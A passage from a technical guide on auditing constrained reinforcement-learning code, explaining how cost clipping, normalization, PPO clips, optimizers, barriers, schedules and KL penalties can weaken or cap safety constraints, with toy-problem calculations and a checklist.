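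Suppose 1 percent of episodes cost 500, the rest cost −1, and the limit is 0. The true average is 5 − 0.99 = 4.01, which violates the limit. Clipping costs at 50 lowers the average to 0.5 − 0.99 = −0.49, so the limit appears to be met and λ falls towards zero. Any clipping bound up to 99 would hide this violation.

Letting λ adjust freely can't fix the problem, because λ responds to the clipped average. Once an episode's cost reaches 50, further cost adds no penalty, so the agent will incur more whenever doing so increases its reward.

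Clipping does less damage if the program clips only the cost signal that trains the policy and updates the multiplier λ from the raw cost. λ then keeps rising until the true average cost meets the limit. This works in the example because 50 is still much worse than −1, so the agent can learn to avoid the severe episodes. It would fail if the agent could only make those episodes milder, say by reducing their cost from 500 to 60, because both values clip to 50 and the training signal would not reflect the improvement.

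Clipping from below makes the constraint stricter. The rectified cost of Peng and colleagues, max(C, 0), clips this way and would raise the average in the example to 5. A cost that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise needs no clipping. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses such costs so that a developer can state the limit as a rate. A limit of 0.01, for example, allows violations in 1 percent of episodes. But these costs count a catastrophic violation the same as a trivial one.

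### Normalized advantages

The policy usually trains on advantages instead of total costs. An action's advantage is an estimate of how much more reward or cost it leads to than the policy's average from the same state. Many programs subtract the mean from the reward advantages A_R and divide by their standard deviation σ_R, then do the same for the cost advantages A_C with σ_C. FSRL does this by default. Leaving out the means, which don't affect the balance, the policy trains on:

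A_R/σ_R − λA_C/σ_C

Multiplying the whole expression by σ_R preserves the balance between its terms and gives A_R − (λσ_R/σ_C)A_C. The multiplier in raw units is therefore λσ_R/σ_C, and a cap of Λ on λ becomes Λσ_R/σ_C. A cap of 5 becomes 50 if σ_R is 10 and σ_C is 1, but 0.5 if those values are swapped. An uncapped λ can adjust to offset this rescaling, but if λ is capped, an auditor has to convert Λ to raw units before comparing it with a bound on λ*.

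The conversion also changes during training. If an episode's cost is 1 when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and the program standardizes those costs directly, σ_C is 0.3 when 10 percent of episodes contain a violation and about 0.1 when 1 percent do. The same λ therefore penalizes each violation about three times as heavily at the lower rate. When a batch contains no violations, the cost advantages are mostly estimation error, and normalization scales that error up to a standard deviation of 1. FSRL's code does not limit this scaling by setting a minimum for σ_C.

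Normalization can also make a capped constraint stronger. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to its own. In the toy problem, which minimizes (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, the reward pushes x up with a strength of 2(3 − x). With this scaling, the cost pushes x down with λ times that strength. Any λ above 1 therefore lowers x, whatever the reward's scale, so a cap of 2 is enough to correct a violation even with ten times the reward. With a cap of 0.9, the reward's push is always stronger than the cost's, and x rises to 3.

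When Stooke and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, the scaling kept the learning curves nearly identical. Without it, the curves differed dramatically, and with the largest rewards λ had not reached its final value when training ended. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* normalizes advantages for a similar reason, and reports that one fixed penalty weight then gave good results across tasks.

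This benefit makes an inadequate cap harder to detect. If someone multiplies every reward by 10, σ_R grows by a factor of 10, so the change cancels out and the violation stays the same even if the cap is too low. To detect the problem, an auditor would have to raise the reward for unsafe behaviour specifically.

### Normalizing before or after combining

Girgis and colleagues study normalization in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains language models by sampling several responses to the same prompt and standardizing their scores within that group. A program can standardize reward and cost separately and then combine them, or combine them into one score and then standardize it. If it combines them first, the effective weight on the standardized cost is λσ_C/σ_S, where λ is the cost's multiplier and σ_C and σ_S are the standard deviations of the cost and the combined score.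 Since σ_S depends on every weight, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the reward and the other constraints.

In the extreme case, every response in a group has the same cost, so the combined scores differ only in the reward term, which is weighted by λ_R. Standardizing the combined scores divides these differences by λ_Rσ_R, and λ_R cancels. The reward then trains the policy at full strength in that group, even if the multipliers have lowered its weight to 0.01. If the program standardizes the reward and cost before combining them, the weight stays at 0.01.

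One of their driving experiments, which trained a vision-language model to plan a car's path, fits this pattern. The target was to stay in the drivable area 99 percent of the time. When they combined the scores before standardizing them, the weight on that constraint rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell towards zero. Compliance still missed the target, while progress along the route, which the main reward encourages, kept increasing. Girgis and colleagues attribute the distortion to differences in scale, and the cancellation may also have contributed. Standardizing first raised compliance on real test scenes from 88.7 to 92.8 percent. Those scenes were chosen to be more challenging, so the shortfall from 99 percent doesn't show how well training enforced the limit.

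Combining first can also make the policy more cautious than the limits require. In a gridworld with lava and a battery to keep charged, Girgis and colleagues set a limit of 1 percent on each type of violation. Combining first kept both violation rates near zero throughout, even though the multipliers were small. Standardizing first let the rates rise towards the limits. The researchers acknowledge that standardizing first doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian either, so the logged multipliers still need converting to raw units.

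Normalizing the cost that updates λ is a more basic mistake. SafePO has separate switches for normalizing rewards and costs. If a program halves the cost before comparing it with a limit of 25, the real limit is 50. Subtracting the mean would be worse, because the average cost would always be zero, so any non-negative limit would appear to be met.

### Dividing the loss by 1 + λ

Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ, as SafePO and FSRL do, because a large multiplier could otherwise cause excessive changes to the policy. The division turns the weights on reward and cost into fractions that add up to 1:

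(A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ) = (1 − u)A_R − uA_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 4, dividing by 1 + λ gives weights of 0.2 on reward and 0.8 on cost. The cost weight is always λ times the reward weight, so the division doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ. It only affects the size of the steps and is harmless on its own.

However, an upper bound on the mixing weight u caps λ, the ratio u/(1 − u), even if the bound is close enough to 1 to look harmless. A bound of 0.9 limits λ to 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a bound of 0.99 limits it to 99.

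Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) use a bounded weight of this kind in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*. They trained robots to minimize a cost such as power use while keeping task performance above a minimum, so their multiplier weights the performance requirement. They bound the multiplier's logarithm so that the cost's share of the total weight never falls below a small number ε, which caps the ratio of the two weights at (1 − ε)/ε.

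The cap didn't bind in the robot-arm experiment. The arm had to reach a target while keeping a cube visible to a camera 95 percent of the time. Visibility had all the weight at first, but the weights later settled at about 80 percent for reaching and 20 percent for visibility. The ratio of visibility to reaching was then about 0.25, far below the cap for any small ε.

Bohez and colleagues show in the same work what can happen when the ratio is too low. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for speed up to a target and subtracted its power use multiplied by a fixed coefficient. This amounts to a fixed penalty for falling short of the target. With the largest coefficient, 0.003, the robot stood still at every target from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. With an adjustable multiplier, it exceeded the targets by only 0.01 to 0.05 metres per second on average.

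Mixing weights don't necessarily cap the ratio. Girgis and colleagues compute theirs with a softmax, which makes them sum to 1. If the program doesn't bound the softmax's inputs, the reward's weight can get as close to zero as necessary, so the ratio has no upper limit.

### The ratio clip in PPO

PPO makes several updates on the same batch of experience. For each action, it tracks the ratio r of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent collected the batch. To keep the policy from moving too far, it clips r to a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. For reward, it maximizes:

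min(r · A_R, clip(r) · A_R)

The min stops the objective from improving once an update has moved an action's probability far enough in the desired direction. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the min keeps the gradient that brings it back.

Since training minimizes cost, the cost term needs the opposite form:

max(r · A_C, clip(r) · A_C)

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *CSPO* both use max in the clipped cost term, while the reward term uses min. The two are consistent, because treating the cost as a negative reward and applying the min form gives the max form. If a programmer copies the reward's min into the cost term, the gradient outside the clipping range is zero where it should be kept and kept where it should be zero.

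Take an action with a cost advantage of 1 whose probability has risen by half, so r = 1.5. The correct form gives max(1.5, 1.2) = 1.5, which still depends on r, so the gradient lowers the probability. The copied form gives min(1.5, 1.2) = 1.2, a constant, and the gradient is zero. The other cases follow in the same way:

| Action | Ratio r | Correct form (max) | Copied form (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
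| Costlier than average | 1.5 | Lowers the probability | No gradient |
| Costlier than average | 0.5 | No gradient | Lowers it further |
| Less costly than average | 1.5 | No gradient | Raises it further |
| Less costly than average | 0.5 | Raises the probability | No gradient |

The copied form removes the correction exactly when the policy has moved in the unsafe direction. A larger λ doesn't help, since it multiplies a gradient of zero. The gradient returns when the agent collects a new batch, because r starts again at 1. The main effect is likely to be slower and less stable correction if the multiplier is uncapped and the run is long. The slower correction may leave the final cost above the limit if the multiplier is capped or the run is short.

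Papers don't always make clear which form the code uses. Stooke and colleagues write that their method uses an "analogous" clipped objective for cost, which a reader could implement either way. A reader can check the code directly by setting the cost advantage to 1 and r to 1.5 and confirming that the gradient of the cost term isn't zero.

Some implementations don't clip the cost term separately. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and clips the result once. The combined advantage is maximized, so min is the right form. FSRL clips only the reward term. This preserves the correction, but the only limit on how far the cost term can push the policy within a batch is a check that stops the updates once the policy has moved too far overall. The check stops reward and cost updates together,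 so it affects only training speed.

FSRL also has an optional second clip, called dual clipping, which limits the reward term when an action with a negative advantage has become much more likely. FSRL doesn't apply it to the cost term. In a program that combines the reward and cost advantages before clipping, the same option would remove the correction for a costly action once its probability ratio passed the second bound.

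### Clipped gradients

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a set maximum. Let g_R be the gradient that improves reward and g_C the gradient that increases cost. Clipping the sum g_R − λg_C shortens it without changing its direction, so the balance between reward and cost stays the same. FSRL's optional clip works this way, but its sum also includes the errors of the networks that predict future reward and cost, so a large prediction error can shrink the policy's step too.

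Clipping the cost term separately can cap the effective multiplier. If the program limits the length of λg_C to M, the effective multiplier can't exceed M divided by the length of g_C. In the toy problem the cost's slope is 1, so M = 2 has the same effect as a multiplier cap of 2, and training ends at x = 2. Clipping the reward gradient at 2 as well doesn't help. Starting from x = 3, the cost term moves x down to 2, where the reward and cost terms both have size 2 and cancel.

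An auditor has to find out whether the program clips g_C before or after multiplying it by λ. If it clips first, a free multiplier can still grow until the cost term is strong enough.

The optimizer can have a similar effect. *Adam* (2014) introduced a widely used optimizer that divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of its size, so multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the step unchanged. This is harmless when one optimizer handles the summed gradient, because the reward and cost gradients are scaled by the same factor. But if a program takes separate reward and cost steps, each with its own Adam optimizer, a λ that has settled at 5 produces almost the same cost step as one that has settled at 500. The multiplier would then have almost no influence on the policy, even though it appears in the code and logs.

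### Limits from the multiplier's own update

SafePO also uses Adam to update the multiplier λ, which starts at 0.001, once per epoch with a learning rate of 0.035. Adam keeps each step at roughly the learning rate or below. In an example from SafePO's documentation, the episode cost is 50 and the limit is 25. The ordinary update would raise λ by 0.035 × 25 = 0.875, whereas Adam raises it by about 0.035 and would do the same if the cost exceeded the limit by 2,500.

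The learning rate and the number of updates therefore limit how high λ can go, even though no cap is set explicitly. SafePO's standard runs last 10 million environment steps. If an epoch has 20,000 steps, that gives 500 updates, which at a learning rate of 0.035 can raise λ to about 500 × 0.035 = 17.5. This limit is approximate because a sudden or growing violation can produce larger updates, up to about 3.2 times the learning rate each with Adam's usual settings.

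In the toy problem, λ* is 4, and λ takes about 115 updates to reach it. With ten times the reward, λ* is 40, and reaching it would take more than 1,100 updates. If that run stops after 500, λ is 17.5 and x is about 2.1, above the limit of 1. Stopping early limits λ as a written cap would, except that λ can rise further if training continues. In the log, λ climbs in a straight line until the run ends, whereas under a written cap it flattens at the maximum.

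The settings needed for this estimate are usually easy to find. OmniSafe's multiplier class takes the initial value, the learning rate and the name of the optimizer as separate arguments. The auditor also needs the number of multiplier updates, which depends on the run length and how often the program updates λ. Updating λ once every ten epochs would cut the estimate from 17.5 to 1.75. Programs that update the logarithm of λ, as *Safe RLHF* does, need a different calculation, because a limit on each step then limits the factor by which λ can grow.

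Resetting the multiplier can impose a much tighter limit. The pseudocode in Gu and colleagues sets λ to 0 at the start of every training iteration, then updates it five times at a rate of 0.001. For λ to reach 1, the excess would have to average 200 in the units of that update. The paper's settings also include a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78, which may be the starting value in the code, so we can't tell from the pseudocode alone how large λ became. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that, early in training, five steps can be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly. They also report that the method quickly stabilized and that its costs fell to zero or nearly zero, so any implicit cap was evidently high enough for those tasks.

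### Moving averages and forgetting

Cost estimates are noisy, so a program may update λ from a moving average:

c̄ ← βc̄ + (1 − β)J_C

If the policy's true cost stops changing, the average converges to it, so smoothing the cost doesn't change the solution, but it does use up training time. With β = 0.99, a starting average of 0, a true cost of 50 and a limit of 25, the average stays below the limit for the first 68 updates, so a multiplier that starts near zero can't begin to rise until then. In the 500-update example, the remaining updates could raise λ only to about 15.

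The solution changes if the effect of past violations on the multiplier λ fades over time. This happens when a developer applies weight decay to λ, which multiplies it by a number slightly below 1 at every update. Suppose each update in the toy problem keeps 90 percent of λ and then adds the current excess. Training settles at λ = 3.33 and x = 1.33, where the excess exactly replaces what λ loses. With ten times the reward, x settles at 2.33. The final violation depends on the reward, so the decay has turned the constraint into a penalty.

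The controller in Stooke and colleagues sets λ from the current excess, the accumulated excess, and the latest increase in cost. Responding to the current excess damps oscillations, and responding to an increase can prevent an overshoot. The accumulated excess is essential because the other two terms are zero once cost settles at the limit, so only the accumulated term can supply the weight λ* that keeps cost there. If λ were just twice the current excess in the toy problem, training would end at x = 2. Stooke and colleagues smooth the other two terms, and the accumulated term can still remove a lasting violation.

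If the coefficient on the accumulated term is small, the length of the run still limits how high λ can rise. FSRL's default coefficients are 0.05 for the current excess, 0.0005 for the accumulated excess and 0.1 for the increase. With these values, the formula in Stooke and colleagues gives a λ of only 0.6 after 500 updates at a steady excess of 2. In their experiments, raising the coefficient on the accumulated term reduced the cost oscillations but eventually reduced the reward too, apparently because λ fluctuated wildly.

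### What to look for in code

| Stabilizer | Effect | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Upper clip on episode cost | Changes the solution if λ responds to the clipped cost | A clamp or minimum applied before the comparison with d |
| Normalized episode cost | Changes the real limit | Scaling or centring before the multiplier update |
| Separately normalized advantages | Turns a cap Λ into Λσ_R/σ_C | Division by each signal's own standard deviation |
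| Combining before normalizing | Makes the effective weights vary by group | One standard deviation computed from the combined score |
| Division by 1 + λ | Speed only | Division of the whole loss, not just the cost term |
| Bounded mixing weight u | Caps λ at u_max/(1 − u_max) | Bounds on u, or on the logarithm of λ |
| PPO ratio clip on cost | Speed if correct; weakens correction if reversed | `max` for a cost to minimize, or one `min` for a combined advantage |
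| Clip on the summed gradient | Speed only | A clip after the program adds reward and cost |
| Clip on the cost gradient | Caps λ if applied after multiplication by λ | Separate clipping calls for reward and cost |
| Separate Adam optimizers | Largely cancels λ | A cost step with its own optimizer |
| Adam on λ | Caps λ at roughly its initial value plus learning rate × updates | Optimizer name, learning rate and number of multiplier updates |
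| Delayed or reset multiplier updates | Lower the value λ can reach | Update interval, and any line that reinitializes λ |
| Moving average of cost | Speed, and the value λ can reach in a short run | Smoothing factor and starting value |
| Decay of λ | Changes the solution | Weight decay, or a factor below 1 on the old λ |

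## Check the schedules and barriers

Some programs anneal the settings that enforce a limit, meaning they change them gradually on a schedule during training. For example, a program might raise a penalty weight from 1 to 100 or tighten a cost limit from 50 to 25. Each update follows the current objective, so the values over the last stretch of training determine what the method enforced. Earlier values only affect the model's parameters at the start of that stretch.

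The length of that stretch depends on how fast the model can still change. In the toy problem, which minimizes (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, a penalty of 5 per unit of violation is enough to hold x at 1. Suppose the developer then switches the penalty off and continues gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.05. Each step closes 10 percent of the distance to x = 3, so x passes 2 after seven steps. If the learning rate had already fallen to 0.0005, seven steps would move x only to 1.014. An auditor therefore has to read the penalty schedule alongside the learning-rate schedule.

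### Penalty weights that fall

Lowering the penalty weight gradually also undoes the constraint, but the change is harder to notice. If the weight falls steadily from 10 to 0 and the model stays at the optimum for the current weight, x stays at 1 until the weight drops below 4, 60 percent of the way through the run. At 80 percent the weight is 2 and x is 2, and the run ends at x = 3. A checkpoint from the middle of training would pass a safety test that the final model fails.

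In a training log, a penalty weight on a decreasing schedule keeps falling even after the cost exceeds the limit, whereas a Lagrangian multiplier would rise. A decreasing schedule may suit a penalty meant only to guide early learning, but not a requirement the finished model must meet.

### Penalty weights that rise

Rising schedules usually go with a quadratic penalty, which charges for the square of the violation. In the toy problem the program minimizes:

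(x − 3)² + (ρ/2) · max(0, x − 1)²

Setting the slope to zero gives a violation of 4/(2 + ρ). With ten times the reward it is 40/(20 + ρ).

| Weight ρ | Violation | Violation with 10 times the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

The violation shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming* sets out the classical method, in which the weight rises without limit over a sequence of problems. A training run stops at a finite weight, so some violation remains, and its size depends on the reward. The developer can still make it small by choosing a large enough weight. Keeping the violation in the toy example below 0.01 takes a weight of about 400, or 4,000 if the rewards are ten times larger.

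Very large weights also cause problems. With ρ = 1,000, gradient descent on the toy problem is stable above the limit only if the step size is below about 0.002. Below the limit, where the penalty is zero, each step that small closes only 0.4 percent of the remaining distance. Hauser (2005) warns that the penalty setting has to become extreme before the solution is close to feasible, and that extreme settings can cause numerical instability. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* explains the trade-off in terms of feedback control. A quadratic penalty acts like a multiplier proportional to the current violation, so a small weight leaves a steady violation and a large one makes training oscillate.

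Some programs adjust the weight in response to the violation instead of following a schedule. In *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to guide a simulated space shuttle, using a quadratic penalty to keep its average actions between −1 and 1. At each gradient step, their procedure doubles the weight if the mean squared violation is more than 1.5 times a target, and halves it if the violation is less than the target divided by 1.5. The weight has no upper bound, so larger rewards can't permanently outweigh the penalty. But the weight rises only when the violation is more than 1.5 times the target, so the effective limit is 1.5 times the target.

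To offset the leftover violation, Williams and colleagues start penalizing actions at 0.9 instead of 1 and set a target of 0.01 for the average penalty. If every state had the same excess, the real limit of 0.015 would allow an action of 1.02. Because the target applies to an average, a policy could also meet it exactly while reaching 1.1 in a quarter of states.

### Logarithmic barriers

A barrier approaches the limit from the safe side. It adds a charge that grows without bound as the cost nears the limit:

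(x − 3)² − (1/t) · log(1 − x)

The barrier parameter t sets how sharply the penalty rises. With a large t, the penalty stays close to zero until x is almost at the limit.

| t | x | Objective above its constrained optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.9975 | 0.010 |

Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that, in a convex problem with m constraints, the loss in the last column is at most m/t. They also show that the barrier implies a multiplier of 1/(t × slack), where slack is the distance to the limit. At t = 10, the slack in the toy problem is 0.0247, which gives a multiplier of 4.05, close to the required 4.

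Multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as multiplying t by 10. It moves x closer to the limit but never past it, so a true barrier enforces the limit at every reward scale. Leaving t too low reduces the reward, but leaving a quadratic penalty's weight too low lets x exceed the limit.

The classical method raises t in steps, typically by a factor of 10 or 20, and starts each problem from the previous solution. Starting with a large t makes the problem hard to solve because the slope changes very quickly near the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, brought barriers to reinforcement learning with a fixed t. In their experiments, a larger t produced more reward and more cost but slower convergence, so they could find a workable value by binary search. *CLARA* (2021), a follow-up on allocating network resources, adapts t instead.

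A fixed barrier can be very cautious. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, an agent collected apples and was allowed to pick up one bomb per episode on average. With the barrier, it ended at about 0.25 bombs, while an agent trained with a competing algorithm used the whole allowance. Both earned almost as much reward as agents with no constraint. Liu and colleagues also state the m/t bound for their method, but in the proof they assume that any point where the Lagrangian's slope is zero is its minimum. That holds for convex problems but can fail for a neural network.

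Noise is a bigger practical problem, because the program only has an estimate of the cost. In the toy problem with t = 10, a slack of 0.025 gives cost a weight of 4. Estimating the slack as 0.005 would raise the weight to 20, and estimating it as 0.045 would lower it to 2.2. Overestimating the cost by more than 0.025 would put the estimate above the limit, where the logarithm is undefined.

### When the policy is already over the limit

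An untrained policy is often infeasible, and a barrier doesn't show how to make it feasible. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a preliminary phase that only searches for a strictly feasible point or proves that none exists. Machine-learning methods often skip that phase. In the apple task, Liu and colleagues also used a limit of 0.1 bombs, although a random policy collects about 0.8. Their pseudocode has no step for an infeasible policy, so the code must have handled that case in some unstated way.

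OmniSafe's version of the algorithm weights cost by κ/(limit − cost), where κ is a setting that corresponds to 1/t. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 35, that weight would be negative and training would reward unsafe behaviour. To prevent this, the code substitutes a constant, `penalty_max`, whenever the weight is negative or larger than that constant. The substitution is necessary, but it turns the barrier into a capped multiplier. The matching documentation page, OmniSafe's *Penalty Function Algorithms*, gives the formula without the substitution.

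Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, extend the barrier past the limit as a straight line with slope t. Outside the limit, this is a fixed penalty on the violation with weight t, so t must exceed the required multiplier by the end of training. They raise t during training, which both strengthens the penalty and sharpens the barrier. Their version of the m/t bound limits how much performance a solution gives up only if the solution is feasible, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find a feasible one.

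Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, move the limit instead. They trained walking robots under more than ten constraints, and at each update they set the working limit to:

max(d, J_C + αd)

Here α is a chosen margin. The current policy is always inside this limit, so the logarithm is always defined. But while the cost is above d, the slack stays at αd, so the barrier puts a constant weight of 1/(tαd) on cost. If the required multiplier is larger than that weight, the policy's cost settles above d, and the working limit settles above that cost.

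In the toy problem, with α = 0.1 and t = 10, the weight is 1 and x settles at 2.5. With t = 1, the weight is 10 and x settles at 0.775. Raising t normally brings a barrier closer to a hard limit, but here it weakens the penalty on a policy outside the limit. Kim and colleagues also standardize the advantages, which rescales the weight again. They trained controllers for seven robots this way, so the weight may well have been high enough for their tasks, but a reader has to calculate it.

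| Method | Weight on cost outside the limit | What the toy problem needs |
|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | `penalty_max` | `penalty_max` above 4 |
| Kervadec and colleagues | t | Final t above 4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1/(tαd) | tα below 0.25 |

A stricter option is to ignore reward until the policy satisfies every constraint. Kim and colleagues considered a version that reduces one constraint violation at a time, but rejected it as inefficient when there are many constraints.

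Other designs don't claim to be hard. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (2024) continues the barrier as a quadratic curve outside the limit and correctly calls the result a soft constraint. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) replaces the logarithm, which becomes too steep near the limit, with a bounded curve. The curve sets the probability that the episode ends at that step, and if it ends, the robot loses its future rewards. If that probability is 0.1 and 50 points of reward are still to come, a violation loses the robot 5 points on average, so a movement that gains more than 5 is worth the risk. As with normalized advantages, multiplying all rewards by 10 wouldn't reveal the trade-off, because the gain and the loss would grow together.

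### Warm-ups and tightening limits

Developers often leave a constraint off at first, or start with a loose limit, so that the policy can learn the task before it has to meet the full constraint. This is reasonable in simulation, where early violations harm nobody. Starting this way doesn't change the solution as long as the final limit applies for long enough.

Suppose the toy limit tightens steadily from 2 to 1 over 100 updates, with a multiplier step size of 0.1. The required multiplier rises from 2 to 4, but the actual multiplier lags behind. If training stops when the limit reaches 1, x is about 1.2, or 0.2 above the limit. Another 50 updates at the final limit reduce the excess to 0.015. A warm-up with the multiplier off also leaves fewer updates for the multiplier to grow. In the earlier 500-update example, leaving it off for half the run lowers the value it can reach from 17.5 to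 about 8.8.

A pause that depends on the violation is riskier than one with a fixed end. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* stops adding to the accumulated violation while the current violation is large, to prevent overshoot, which is hard to reverse under a strict limit. If the policy must be safe 99.9 percent of the time, even perfect safety exceeds the requirement by only 0.001, so the accumulated total can shrink by at most 0.001 per update.

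The pause can become permanent, though. This can happen in the toy problem if λ is the current excess plus the accumulated excess, and accumulation pauses while the excess is above 1.5. The first update sets λ to 2, which brings x down to 2. The excess is then 1, so accumulation starts and x falls to 1. With ten times the reward, the same λ brings x down only to about 2.9. The excess stays above 1.5 and accumulation never starts, so the response is weakest for the largest violations.

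### Multipliers that may only rise

Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, trained a controller for a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear plant to follow changes in electricity demand while keeping two temperatures within limits. Each constraint's multiplier starts at 0, rises while the constraint is violated and otherwise stays the same. Sun and colleagues chose this rule to stop the policy from swinging between safe and unsafe behaviour.

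The controller violated its limits 0.15 percent of the time in tests, compared with 0.33 percent for the best of five fixed weights and 37 percent for the weakest. The tests didn't include a multiplier that can also fall, so the results support learning the weight more than the rule that it can only rise.

A one-way multiplier keeps the constraint hard, because any lasting violation still raises it without limit. But it can't come back down after an overshoot. In the earlier example of a slow-learning model, a one-way multiplier would leave x at −7 instead of letting it return to 1. Noise also pushes the multiplier up. If each cost estimate in the toy problem is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, λ keeps rising until even the high estimates meet the limit, at x = 0.

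Penalizing only the violation avoids this excess caution, since any λ above 4 then gives x = 1, but it causes other problems when constraints compete. Kervadec and colleagues tested such a method on prostate scans, where a network had to outline the organ using only a box drawn around it. After 200 epochs, the average multiplier for one constraint had reached 350 million, and the outlines did not overlap the organ at all. Their extended barrier scored 0.813 for overlap, where 1 is a perfect match.

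Kervadec and colleagues attribute the growth to constraints that raise one another's multipliers. The constraint itself probably also contributed, because it required the total probability assigned to pixels outside the box to be zero. A softmax always assigns some probability to every option, so a small violation always remained and pushed the multiplier up.

### How a limit on divergence became a penalty

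Reinforcement-learning algorithms have long restricted how far a policy may move, usually measured by KL divergence, and that restriction has taken most of the forms above. It can apply to two different distances, one from the policy that collected the latest batch of experience and the other from a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The second is common in language-model training.

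Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, treats the first distance as a constraint. Liu and colleagues summarize each update as maximizing estimated reward subject to an average divergence of at most δ. A line search checks each proposed step and shortens it if necessary, so a larger reward can't justify exceeding the limit. Kim and colleagues chose TRPO for this reason. They found PPO easier to implement but less stable.

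PPO, which followed in 2017, replaced the constraint with either a penalty on the divergence or a clip on the probability ratio. The doubling and halving rule in Williams and colleagues is modelled on PPO's adaptive penalty. A later controller for language models adjusts the penalty coefficient β by a clipped error. With typical settings, it works like this:

e = KL/target − 1, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

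β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

The clip limits each change in β to 2 percent, so a divergence of ten times the target raises β no faster than one of 1.2 times the target. At that rate, raising β tenfold takes about 116 updates. Since β has no upper bound, the clip slows enforcement but doesn't let extra reward permanently offset the penalty for exceeding the limit.

When the penalty coefficient β is fixed, a policy can diverge further from the reference model in exchange for enough extra reward. Suppose the reference model chooses equally between two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy picks the better response 73 percent of the time, at a divergence of 0.11. If the rewards are ten times larger, it picks that response almost always, and the divergence rises to 0.69, nearly the maximum possible here.

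PPO's ratio clip doesn't firmly limit how far the policy moves either. Suppose a policy chooses equally between two actions with advantages of 1 and −1. Clipping the ratio at 0.8 and 1.2 is meant to keep the better action's probability at or below 0.6. But the first update on a batch starts from a ratio of 1, where the clip has no effect. One gradient step of size 1 on the policy's log-odds raises the probability to 0.62, or to 0.99 if the advantages are ten times larger. The gradient is then zero, so it doesn't move the policy back. Normalizing the advantages stops the reward scale from affecting how far the policy moves, but the step size still does.

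Many programs therefore add a separate check. Sun and colleagues stop updating on a batch when the divergence reaches a threshold. OmniSafe's *Base On-policy Algorithms* describes a loop that stops only after the policy has exceeded the divergence limit. TRPO's line search would have rejected the step that exceeded the limit.

Some current language-model training drops the divergence term altogether. In the documentation for verl, an open-source training library, *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* lists the clipped objective as the component that limits policy updates. The clip limits how far the model moves from the version that generated the latest batch. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline (OPO)* describes a method that maximizes expected reward alone and always trains on fresh responses from the current model. Every probability ratio therefore starts at 1, so a clip would have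 no effect. If a safety argument relies on the trained model staying close to a reference model that passed its tests, the developer has to measure that distance on the final model, because nothing in this objective limits it.

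## Work out which guarantees survive

Papers on constrained training often include a proof that their method meets the limit. The proof covers the update as written in the paper, so a stabilizer in the code can break one of the proof's assumptions. For each guarantee, an auditor can find what the proof assumes and work out what still holds for the code.

### The best solution meets the limit

The most basic guarantee is that the best solution of the Lagrangian problem satisfies the constraint. This requires that λ can take any non-negative value. If λ is capped at Λ, training instead minimizes f(x) + Λ · max(0, g(x)), and the best solution may violate the constraint.

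There is still a bound on how far it can exceed it. Let x* be the best feasible solution, x_Λ the best solution of the capped problem, and v the violation at x_Λ. Since x* has no violation, its penalized objective is just f(x*), and x_Λ does at least as well:

f(x_Λ) + Λv ≤ f(x*)

Rearranging gives v ≤ (f(x*) − f(x_Λ))/Λ. The numerator is the reward gained by the violation. Before training nobody knows it, but it can't exceed the difference between the best feasible result and the best result with no constraint at all. So:

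violation ≤ (reward given up by complying) / Λ

In the toy problem, which minimizes (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, the objective is 4 at x = 1 and 0 at the unconstrained minimum. With Λ = 2, the bound on the violation is 4/2 = 2. Training ends at x = 2, where the violation is 1 and the objective is 1. Using the measured gain tightens the bound to (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

The derivation doesn't use convexity, so the bound also applies to neural networks if training finds the best solution. But the bound can allow large violations. If breaking the limit could earn 50 units of reward and the cap is 5, it allows 10 units of violation, so a policy with a cost limit of 25 could end at 35. We can't derive a tighter bound from these two numbers alone, because a task might give exactly 5 units of reward for each of those 10 units of cost, and violating the limit would then score as well as complying. Guaranteeing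 a violation of at most 0.1 would take a cap of 500.

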